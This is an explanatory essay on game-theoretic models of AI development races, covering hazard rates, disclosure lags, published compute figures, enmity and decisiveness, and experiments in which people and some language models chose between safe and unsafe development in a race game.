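Whether developers race or pace depends on how dangerous the technology is. If the hazard rate is below 0.5, racing is worth more than pacing, and a developer can get at least the value of racing by racing on its own, whatever its rival does, so no equilibrium has both developers pacing forever. If the hazard rate is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium. Always racing is not, because a developer that is ahead would rather wait at the threshold for a while and let its rival catch up, even if it expects the rival to keep racing.

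Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Both developers would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case with an equivalent level of danger, in which a developer with a small lead faces a rival that will never slow down. The leader gets 0.3396 if it lets the rival catch up and then races again, and 0.3448 if it races from the start, a small difference but enough to keep the race going.

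The lower boundary is the gap between the maximum speed and the speed of safety research, multiplied by the growth in profits when both developers advance, which gives (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The upper boundary multiplies the same gap by the growth from a developer's own progress alone, which gives (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. If the danger grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace the hazard rate with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing would be worth the same. These results cover strategies that depend only on the developers' current positions, but the lower boundary also applies when developers can punish past behaviour by racing forever, provided the hazard rate never rises above the upper boundary.

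Pacing is also harder if capability is already ahead of safety. At a hazard rate of 0.75, two equally advanced developers above the threshold would pause only if safety research needed less than about 0.085 units of time to catch up. If it needed longer, they would keep racing, because by pausing they would give up growth and still be exposed to the danger.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

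Rivals may not see a developer's model until its release, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between when a developer gains a capability and when its rival can observe it. The capability starts to earn money and create risk only when it becomes public. Both developers keep to a slower pace until either sees that the other has sped up, and then they race forever.

A developer that secretly speeds up gains a lead before its rival can react. With a hazard rate of 0.75, cheating is worth:

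B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.25L)) ÷ 2.25 + e^(−2.25L) ÷ 2.75

The first term covers the period from when the faster models come out until the rival's response comes out, and the second covers everything after. The rate of 2.25 is the discount rate of 3, minus 2 for the cheat's own progress, plus 0.5 for the rival's slower progress, plus the hazard rate of 0.75. Once the rival races too, its progress adds 1 instead of 0.5, which raises the rate to 2.75.

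Cheating is worth 1 ÷ 2.75, or 0.36, with no lag and 1 ÷ 2.25, or 0.44, with an endless lag. Pacing is worth 0.4, so at some lag in between, a developer is indifferent between the two. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives e^(−2.25L) = 0.55, so L*, the longest lag at which pacing is worth at least as much as cheating, is about 0.27. With a hazard rate of 0.9, the same steps give e^(−2.4L) = 0.232 and an L* of about 0.61.

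| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

When the technology is more dangerous, developers can be deterred from cheating even if their rivals would take longer to find out, because cheating is more likely to end in disaster. With a lag of 0.27, a developer that cheats builds a lead that makes its profits 14 per cent higher than if the two were level, but it also runs an 18 per cent risk of disaster before its rival's faster models come out. With a hazard rate of 0.9 and a lag of 0.61, the lead raises profits by 36 per cent and the risk is 42 per cent.

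The speed of disclosure therefore matters only for technology with a hazard rate between 0.5 and 1. Below that range, developers race even if they can see everything their rivals do, and at 1 or above they can pace without seeing anything. Within the range, a short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing together is an equilibrium at every lag. Faster safety research can also substitute for faster disclosure. If the threshold moved at 80 per cent of the maximum speed instead of half, the upper boundary would fall from 1 to 0.4, and developers could keep pacing at a hazard rate of 0.75 however long the lag.

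These lags are measured in model time, not in days or months. One unit of model time is how long a developer working at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability, which multiplies its profits by about 7.4 if its rival makes no progress. At a discount rate of 3, a profit one unit of time away is worth only 5 per cent of the same profit today. If the unit were a year, the developers would be implausibly impatient. If it were ten years, their discount rate would be a more believable 30 per cent a year, but racing would raise profits by only about 22 per cent a year. To judge whether a lag of three months is short enough, one would first have to estimate the hazard rate and the gains from progress, and people who disagree about AI disagree about both.

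### From stops and capability to compute

In these models, developers can see whether a rival has stopped or how capable it is, but not how much compute it uses. Whether a compute figure could substitute for that information depends on what developers can learn from it and when.

In *Racing to Ruin*, news that a developer has stopped is never false. A compute figure is much less conclusive. If a developer's training compute drops to almost nothing in March, it may have stopped for good, finished one run and not yet begun the next, or moved its chips to serving customers. No figure can show that a developer will never resume. A steady total is ambiguous too, since a developer could halt its largest run and use the same chips for experiments.

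In the September model, information about training compute would help if it revealed capability that a developer hasn't yet made public, but it is uncertain whether compute tracks capability closely enough. Disclosure at the start of a training run would be promising because a run can take months, and rivals would know that something was coming before the capability existed. A figure published with the finished model would come too late to shorten the lag. Compute figures also wouldn't reveal that a developer had sped up by finding a more efficient way to train.

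Fudenberg and Koh suggest a different way to shorten the lag: an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) that would track a developer's internal progress. Amodei proposed such evaluators in September. They could observe capability directly, which is closer to what the theory requires, but they would shorten the lag for rivals only if their findings reached the rivals quickly. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and has developers publish their capability findings immediately, so nobody can get ahead.

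### Daily compute accounts

Compute is useful to track because outsiders could count it often. Under one proposal, every developer would publish audited accounts of its total compute spending roughly every day, divided between training and inference (running finished models for users). The accounts would include chips rented through intermediaries. Public companies already report their cash flow, though far less often. Rivals have a strong motive to watch one another's figures, and the public could watch them too.

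This would resolve some of the ambiguity in a single figure. If training fell to zero in March while inference rose by the same amount, the accounts would show that the developer had moved its chips. If both fell and stayed low for months, a real slowdown would be the more likely explanation. The proposal concedes that developers might disguise work on their most ambitious models as work on other products. It relies on severe financial and criminal penalties for executives to deter outright fraud, and argues that auditors would still find hidden spending more easily than hidden dangers inside a model.

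Daily figures could cut the detection lag from months to days, but developers would have to decide how to react to them. In the September model, pacing depends on a threat to race forever at the first sign of cheating, which works because the signs are never wrong. If an innocent change in a developer's accounts looked like cheating on one day in a thousand, the chance of at least one false alarm within a year would be about 31 per cent for each developer. Rivals could wait for 30 suspicious days in a row before reacting, which would prevent nearly all false alarms if they arose independently from day to day. But that would give a real cheat a 30-day head start, so the effective lag would be a month despite the daily figures.

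The proposal also has a different purpose from the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh study. It assumes that no developer will stop voluntarily just before reaching AGI, and that the first to get there would try to do so in secret and make its lead permanent. The accounts are meant to expose a sudden acceleration so that rivals can warn others and have time to catch up. Developers who had agreed to pace themselves might not cheat if they knew their rivals would see it and race. Without such an agreement, a jump in one developer's figures would only give the others a reason to speed up.

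## The view that knowing where rivals stand makes a race more dangerous

A developer that thinks it is a year ahead has time to spend months on safety testing. If it learns that a rival is only weeks behind, it could lose its lead during those months, so accurate information gives it a reason to test less. The best-known formal model of an AI race is based on this mechanism. The model deals with what teams know about capability, not about training compute, and it supports a narrower warning than the paper's summary suggests.

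### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that appeared in a journal in 2016, imagine several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is:

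score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's safety level, *s*, then affects the outcome. The AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

In the model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's win. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's win is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which extends the model, gives the example of *e* = 0.4, where a rival's win is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. It also describes capability as how fast a firm could work without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Compute would be one of those resources, so a compute figure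 would reveal only part of a team's capability.

The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If full precautions take three months, µ = 1 means that the fastest team is at most three months faster than the slowest, so even the slowest team can catch a fully careful leader by skipping all precautions. With µ = 2, the gap can be as wide as six months, and a team that skips all precautions recovers only three of those months.

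### What each team knows

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. With two teams, each solution takes a few lines.

If the teams don't know even their own capability, they choose the same *s* and each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between getting *s* and getting *s*(1 − *e*). But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/2. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

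*s* × *e*/µ = 1/2, so *s* = µ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, safety rises with capability. Suppose every team chooses *s* = *kx* for some number *k*. A team that cuts its safety by ε then overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − *k*) more capable than itself, because a stronger rival gives up part of its lead by taking more precautions. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *ek*/(1 − *k*) = 1, so *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk in this case, because extra risk harms a team only when it would have won anyway, and a weak team seldom would have.

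If everyone's capability is public, the leader looks at its lead, *D*. To overtake, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which would give it about *s* − *D* instead of the *s*(1 − *e*) it gets by coming second. Overtaking isn't worth it as long as:

*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

The leader therefore sets its safety at *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and takes just enough risk to stay ahead. At maximum enmity, it takes precautions only for as long as its lead lasts. If it is one month ahead and full precautions take three months, it takes one month of precautions and runs a 67 per cent risk of disaster. At *e* = 0.5 it can take two months of precautions, because its rival would rather come second to a fairly safe project than win with a dangerous one.

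Two randomly drawn capabilities differ by µ/3 on average. When capabilities are public, the average risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(3*e*) if µ is no greater than *e*. If µ is greater, some leads are large enough for complete safety, and the average risk is *e*/µ − *e*²/(3µ²). The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | µ | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
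|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

### Learning about oneself and learning about rivals

The abstract of *Racing to the Precipice* states that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. The formulas support only part of this. Complete ignorance is always safest, but when teams that already know their own capability also learn their rivals', the risk may rise, fall or stay the same. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public information can be safer than private when µ and enmity are both low. With two teams at an enmity of 0.5, public information is more dangerous only if µ is above about 1.67. At maximum enmity, it is more dangerous whenever µ is above 1.

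A developer that reads a rival's compute figures learns only about the rival. In the first row of the table, the whole increase from 50 to 67 per cent comes from teams learning their own capability, not their rival's. In the second row, learning the rival's capability reduces the risk by a quarter.

Whether the rise in danger from complete ignorance is relevant depends on how well developers can judge their own capability. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams were in effect ignorant of it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. Since then, models trained with more compute have generally performed better, so a developer in 2026 has a better idea of what its resources will produce. Disclosure would then give developers who already know their own capability some knowledge of their rivals'. If developers are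 still as ignorant as they were in 2013, a list of compute totals won't change that, because it doesn't show which approach will work.

Learning about rivals increases risk the most, in relative terms, when µ is high, meaning that skipping precautions gains a team little compared with the differences in capability between teams. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the leader takes big risks whenever the rival is close, even if both teams are strong. At *e* = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 9.7 per cent if they know everyone's.

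The averages also hide large differences between races. Let *e* and µ both be 1, and let the leader's capability be 0.9. If the leader doesn't know its rival's capability, it sets its safety at 0.45 and the risk is 55 per cent. If it learns that the rival is at 0.8, the risk rises to 90 per cent. If it learns instead that the rival is at 0.1, the risk falls to 20 per cent.

More competitors usually increase the risk. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60 per cent when teams know nobody's capability, from 56 to 72 per cent when they know only their own, and from 42 to 67 per cent when they know everyone's. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and precautions do little to slow them down. With many teams, the winner is then unlikely to be weak, so at µ = 5 the risk falls from 3 to 1.3 per cent.

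Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage teams to share more when µ and enmity are both low, and to keep what they know secret when either is high. They admit that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites their model, argues that racing already encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks openly.

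### A sharp line between winning and losing

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* calls this a "cliff". Suppose two equally capable teams both choose a safety level of 0.5. If one of them drops to 0.499, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100%, while the risk of disaster rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Each team therefore has a reason to undercut the other until hardly any safety is left.

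In practice, a slightly better-resourced developer can still lose because its approach fails or its rival has a good idea. The post replaces the cliff with a probability of winning that rises smoothly with effort. A developer should then move resources from safety to speed only if:

(relative fall in the chance of a safe AI) ÷ (relative rise in the chance of winning) < relative loss if the rival wins

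For example, suppose a developer could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative rise of 10 per cent, by letting its chance of building a safe AI fall from 80 to 76 per cent, a relative fall of 5 per cent. The left side is then 5/10, or 0.5. Suppose also that the rival is just as careful. If the rival's success would be worth 70 per cent as much to the developer as its own, the relative loss is 0.3 and the developer should keep its precautions. If it would be worth only 30 per cent as much, the loss is 0.7 and the developer should cut them. Smoothing therefore still leaves a reason to cut precautions, but only for a developer that values its own success much more than its rival's.

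This also helps to explain why information was harmful. According to the post, uncertainty about rivals' capabilities works somewhat like luck in the original model, since a team that can't see its rival's capabilities can't tell exactly where winning turns into losing. Making capabilities public lets it find that point. If luck already blurs the outcome, there is no exact point to find, so disclosure should do less damage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have since rebuilt the model so that the role of luck can be varied, and found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads are nearly decisive.

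In the smooth version, the effect of learning about a rival also depends on which fact the developer learns. If the rival turns out to be twice as careful, and its success would be worth 60 per cent as much as the developer's own, then the rival's victory is worth more on average than the developer's (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), and the developer should take more care. In one of the post's examples, which a reader corrected, the rival is reckless, and the developer can raise its chance of winning to as much as 50 per cent by becoming equally reckless. It should start cutting safety only if its chance of winning starts below 25 per cent. A developer might learn from compute figures that it is that far behind, but not whether its rival is careful.

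### One choice and no replies

Fudenberg and Koh class the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues as a static game, in which firms make once-and-for-all decisions. A team therefore cannot notice that a rival has kept its full testing programme and respond by keeping its own. Armstrong and colleagues do describe a process over time, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others until nobody gains by trimming further, but the teams respond only to cuts, never to restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, where firms can also respond to restraint, hidden capability makes pacing harder, the opposite of the 2013 warning.

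Repeated play may not make developers more cooperative, though. A commenter on *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* suggests a game of hundreds of rounds in which players receive money and power each round in proportion to what they have invested in capability. A developer that holds back for safety in the early rounds would have less to spend in later ones. The commenter thinks this is closer to how AI companies behave, because a company can't hire a large research team without something profitable to show.

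The static model also leaves out bargaining, which the timing of disclosure could greatly affect. At *e* = 1 and µ = 1 with public capabilities, each of two teams expects a payoff of 0.17 before it learns who is ahead. If both promised complete safety, each would expect 0.5, so both would agree to do so before knowing their positions. Once they know, the team that is behind gets nothing with or without the promise, so it has no reason to agree unless the leader offers it a share of the prize.

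Bova and colleagues study such an offer, a windfall clause under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing matters less when the winner keeps less, so the clause lowers the effective enmity. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and value the money donated at 60 per cent of money kept. By the paper's formulas, this lowers an enmity of 1 to 0.625. At µ = 1, the risk with public capabilities falls from 67 to 49 per cent, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.28 even after the donation. If the firms knew only their own capabilities, the risk after the pledge would be 59 per cent, so disclosure makes the race safer, whereas it made no difference before the pledge.

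Bova and colleagues also find that firms rarely want to withdraw from the clause once they learn where everyone stands. This finding depends on the clause being enforceable, and they concede that a company with transformative AI might gain enough power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### How people play when they can see a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people react to their position in a race. The 338 participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them forward a step and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also raised their own risk of a setback at the end, up to a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Each race lasted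 at least five rounds, after which every further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it.

The results did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance. Players with a 90 per cent ceiling were no more careful than those with a 60 per cent ceiling, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players responded to each other. When a player was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent. Players also chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. The evidence for the effect of being ahead was weaker, because the effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another.

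These results support the idea that bad news about one's position leads to corner-cutting. However, the experiment had no group that raced without seeing the rival, so it doesn't show whether hiding the score would have made players more careful. Unsafe play also endangered only the player who chose it, whereas a disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model harms everyone.

### Openness and a tighter race

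Bostrom, who helped create the model, took up the wider question of openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which mainly considers developers who release their source code and publish their algorithms. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mostly in computation and data, so more of them can reach the frontier and they finish closer together.

Bostrom worries mainly that a leader in a tight race can't pause. If the last piece of safety work takes six months and can begin only once the rest of the system is finished, a team that stops to do it may lose the lead to a less careful one. With enough competitors, somebody will probably go ahead without the safeguards. A tight race also rules out safety measures that make a system worse at its job. For example, only a developer with a long lead could use a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower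 than an unsafe one.

This mechanism differs from the one in the 2013 model. Publishing code makes rivals more equal, whereas publishing a capability score or a compute figure only shows them how equal they already are. In the model's terms, shared code lowers µ, which increases the danger whatever the teams know. With public capabilities and *e* = 1, halving µ from 2 to 1 raises the risk from 42 to 67 per cent. Bostrom's strongest objection to openness therefore doesn't apply directly to compute figures.

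He is less sure about openness regarding capabilities, which he says has a "mixed effect". In some models it may worsen the race, but it also helps society prepare, and it could direct more money to safety research if the risks turn out to be serious. It would also help a government see when to take control of a leading project, and that prospect might make developers reluctant to disclose anything. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good as long as it doesn't give away too much else, and that openness about a project's goals can reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

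### A published figure as a target

Bostrom's argument suggests one way that published compute figures could speed up a race, though he doesn't discuss such figures himself. He observes that computing power is fairly easy to exchange for wealth, while a breakthrough in algorithms may depend on a few people and some luck. A developer that learns it is behind on compute knows what to buy and how much, whereas it may not know what to do about being behind on ideas.

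Suppose a developer is planning a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP when a rival declares one of 3 × 10^26. The developer could raise its plan to 4 × 10^26, and the rival could then raise its own. After six increases of a third each, the latest run would be about 5.6 times the size of the rival's first. Investors and journalists could add to the pressure, because compute figures are easy to rank even when they are a poor guide to which model is better.

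But secrecy can lead to a higher target. If the developer knew only that its rival's run was somewhere between 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have to plan for more than 8 × 10^26 to be sure of having the larger one. Learning that the figure was 3 × 10^26 would let it cut its plan by more than half and still have the larger run. Also, not every increase after a disclosure would be a response to it. At the fourfold annual growth that Rahman and colleagues used, a run that starts six months after another would be twice as large anyway. Publishing a figure worsens the race only if it leads developers to use more compute than they would have otherwise.

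### Proof that scale pays

A compute figure can also change what rivals believe about the technology. Rivals can test an impressive new model after its release, but they may not know whether its quality comes from a better method or just a larger training run. Epoch AI wanted researchers to report their compute partly so that others could tell these apart. A competitor could use the same information to judge whether spending more would get it a similar result.

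A developer might be deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a much larger training run that would earn $3 billion if scale alone were enough, and nothing otherwise. The run is worth it only if the developer puts the chance of success above one in three. At an initial estimate of 25 per cent, it would not go ahead. If a rival's disclosure raised that estimate to 50 per cent, the run would have an expected profit of $500 million and the developer would proceed. The disclosure would have this effect by making the investment look safer, even if the developer did not feel threatened.

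Governments have faced a similar problem with weapons. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, note that states have reason to hide their capabilities because even showing that something is possible can attract competitors. Their example of a public demonstration is Sputnik. Before the Soviet launch in October 1957, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but President Eisenhower had given low priority to launching the American satellite quickly. He raised that priority after Sputnik, and an American satellite was in orbit by the end of January 1958. Sputnik also showed the Americans that they were behind, so the case can't separate the effect of learning that a satellite was possible from the effect of learning that a rival had launched one first.

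Proof from a rival's figure that scale helps may come too late to matter to the leading AI developers, who have been enlarging their training runs for years. It could still influence a government or a wealthy company that has not yet entered the race. A surprisingly small figure might also encourage outsiders by showing that entry is cheaper than they thought, though it might equally lead the leading developers to question their largest projects. The Chinese company DeepSeek raised both possibilities when it reported a low training cost for a strong model.

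## The view that the effect depends on how close the rivals are

A developer has a reason to cut its testing short if it learns that a rival is weeks behind, but has time to test if the rival is two years behind. The same kind of disclosure could therefore make one race more dangerous and another safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 2023, worked out when each effect is larger. Their answer depends on how far the leader's technology is ahead of its nearest rival's, which is called the capability gap, and on how much luck goes into winning.

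### A race with some luck in it

The model describes two states racing to build a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI or a biological weapon. It keeps three variables from Armstrong and colleagues' model: capability (up to a maximum of µ), safety level (*s*) and enmity (*e*). Emery-Xu and colleagues use "performance" for a state's score, which is its capability minus its safety level.

In the older model, the better performer always wins. Here it only has a better chance:

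chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in performance))

The number *m* measures decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning the race. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. When *m* is very large, even the smallest lead decides the race, and the model becomes the older one.

Full precautions reduce performance by one unit. If they take a year, a lead of 0.1 equals about five weeks. A developer with that lead has a 55 per cent chance of winning when *m* is 2, 65 per cent when *m* is 6, and 88 per cent when *m* is 20.

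The effect of luck is easiest to see when two developers know that they are exactly level. A small cut in safety, ε, then raises a developer's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, where it was ε/µ for teams that knew nothing in the older model. Balancing gain and cost as before gives:

*s* × *e* × *m*/4 = 1/2, so *s* = 2/(*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1

The case where the rivals are unequal has to be solved numerically. The table gives the risk of disaster at an enmity of 0.9 when both developers know the gap between them and full precautions take a year.

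| Decisiveness (*m*) | Level | 3 months apart | 6 months apart | 12 months apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 63% | 58% | 46% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 77% | 54% | 4% |

In the two more decisive races, a known gap of a year removes most of the danger. When luck matters most, an unequal race is more dangerous than a level one. Level rivals take every precaution because cutting corners gains them too little. In an unequal race, there is a small risk because the weaker developer skimps on safety and occasionally wins.

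### Two opposite effects of the same news

A simple case shows how disclosure can help or harm. Suppose there is no luck, enmity is 1 and capabilities lie anywhere between 0 and 1. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead. When nobody knows any capability, including their own, everyone chooses a safety level of 0.5. Making capabilities public therefore makes the outcome safer only if the gap is more than 0.5, which is true of a quarter of randomly drawn pairs. The average risk of disaster falls from 50 to 33 per cent for those pairs and rises to 78 per cent for the rest.

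Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, treat total ignorance as the least that states could know, and think it more realistic that each knows its own capability but not its rival's. Disclosure then helps more often than under total ignorance. At this level of enmity, a leader that can't see its rival's capability sets its safety at half its own capability, so disclosure makes it more careful if the rival is less than half as capable. This happens in half of all pairs, and the gains and losses cancel out, so the average risk is 67 per cent with or without disclosure.

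### When public information is safer

When the model includes luck, disclosure can make the race either safer or more dangerous. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6, so disclosure makes the race safer. When *m* is above 6, disclosure makes the race more dangerous. As *m* approaches 0, nobody takes any risk, whether information is private or public.

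When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from rivals that know they are close. A small cut in safety changes the odds of winning most when the chances are near even, so these rivals have much less reason to cut corners once luck plays a larger part. When capabilities are private, the danger comes from weak developers that gamble without knowing how capable their rival is, and more luck changes their decisions less. The risk under public information therefore falls faster as *m* falls, and below 6 it is lower than the risk under private information.

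For the same µ and enmity, disclosure raises the risk in races that capability largely decides but where luck still plays a part. When luck plays no part, the formulas give a risk of 49 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager applied the result to AI companies in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. They concluded that revealing capabilities is beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warned against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

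### How decisive the AI race is

Decisiveness can change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer to a bomb another year of spending would bring them. By 1942 the United States could forecast accurately how long its bombs would take, and it greatly increased its funding. The model implies that sharing capabilities would have been safer at the start of that race than near the end.

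For AI, the evidence is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, which describes most new frontier models fairly well. However, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), the first draft of their paper, pointed out that AI can advance through more computing power or through several kinds of better algorithm, so a developer with the most chips could still lose to one with a better idea.

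Their forum summary offers some indirect evidence that the race is not very decisive. The leading AI labs regularly published their capability results and still invested heavily in safety, whereas the 2013 model predicts that close rivals would invest almost nothing in it. But low enmity between labs would also lead them to invest in safety, as would customers who refuse to buy unreliable products.

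Compute figures could also change how much developers believe compute decides the race. If published figures showed that the larger training run nearly always produced the better model, a developer would conclude that a small lead in compute mattered a lot and would have more reason to trade safety for speed. It would have less reason to do so if smaller runs often produced the better model.

### The developer that is behind

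A developer that learns it is behind might give up. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and it appears in models of patent races, in which firms compete to make an invention first. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole published one such model in 1983, and Harris and Vickers another in 1987.

Suppose a firm must spend 20 to stay in a race for a prize of 100. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning, it expects a profit of 30 and stays in. If it then learns that its real chance is 10 per cent, it expects to lose 10 and drops out. Hiding the standings would have kept it in the race. Emery and colleagues cite a 2019 model by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir with a similar result: players who are behind try harder when they can't see their rivals' progress than when they know they are losing.

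This is an argument for disclosure if the aim is to slow the race down, but a weaker one if the aim is safety. A firm pays for its research whether it wins or loses, but the risk from skipping precautions matters to it only if it wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public and there is no luck, the laggard's safety level is 1 − *e* times the leader's, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0.9, it is a tenth of the leader's. The model also fixes each side's budget, so the laggard can't respond by spending less or leaving the race.

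A careless laggard does no harm in the basic model, because only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. But real AI developers that come second still release their models, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's precautions count. If the leader is far ahead and chooses complete safety (1) while the laggard chooses 0.1, the risk of disaster in the basic model is zero. If both counted equally and neither changed its behaviour, overall safety would be 0.55 and the risk would be 45 per cent, so a wide gap would no longer be reassuring.

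Both developers would change their behaviour, because each would bear less of the harm from its own carelessness. If nobody knows anything and there is no luck, the formula with µ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9 gives a risk of 20 per cent when only the winner's precautions count, and 56 per cent when both sides' precautions count equally.

Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, who modelled a race that unfolds over time, found wider gaps more dangerous when enmity between rivals is high and less dangerous when it is low. If so, revealing a large lead would calm rivals only if they didn't much mind losing.

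### What people did when they could see the gap

The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han shows how people behave when they can see whether they are behind. Of the 471 people they recruited online, 340 finished. After every round, each player saw both players' last moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

If both players chose safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player with the most progress at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner's risk of losing everything was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk set for their group (10, 60 or 90 per cent).

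Under these rules, a small lead could greatly increase what a player earned. In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the stopping rule, two players who always chose safe would earn 59 units each. If one made a single unsafe choice, it would finish half a step ahead and take the whole prize. Even under the 90 per cent ceiling, its risk would be only 10 per cent, so it could expect about 99 units. But if both always chose unsafe under that ceiling, each could expect only about 7.

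From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time under the 10 per cent ceiling and 56 per cent of the time under the other two ceilings. Seeing everything about each other did not lead most pairs to settle on safe play, even when unsafe play was very costly.

According to the paper's title, falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence is narrower. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26 per cent (p = 0.048). This result depended on including the player's first move in the analysis. After a player had chosen unsafe, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice instead rose with each step of lead, by about 19 per cent if the rival had played safe and 23 per cent if the rival had also played unsafe. Position had no significant effect at the 5 per cent level in a simpler analysis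 that did not separate these cases.

Even the clearest case has another explanation. Only winners could suffer a setback, and an unsafe move always earned more in the round itself, so a player who was sure of losing gained by choosing unsafe even without fearing falling behind or hoping to catch up. A real developer with a failing product would have customers and a reputation to lose.

According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier research on contests, people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the prize, though the effect varies with the rules and with past results. That pattern is more consistent with laggards skimping on safety than with them giving up. This experiment did not test disclosure directly, which would require showing the standings to some pairs and hiding them from others under the same rules.

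### Language models in the same race

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), compared the choices of seven language models with those of 340 people from the earlier experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

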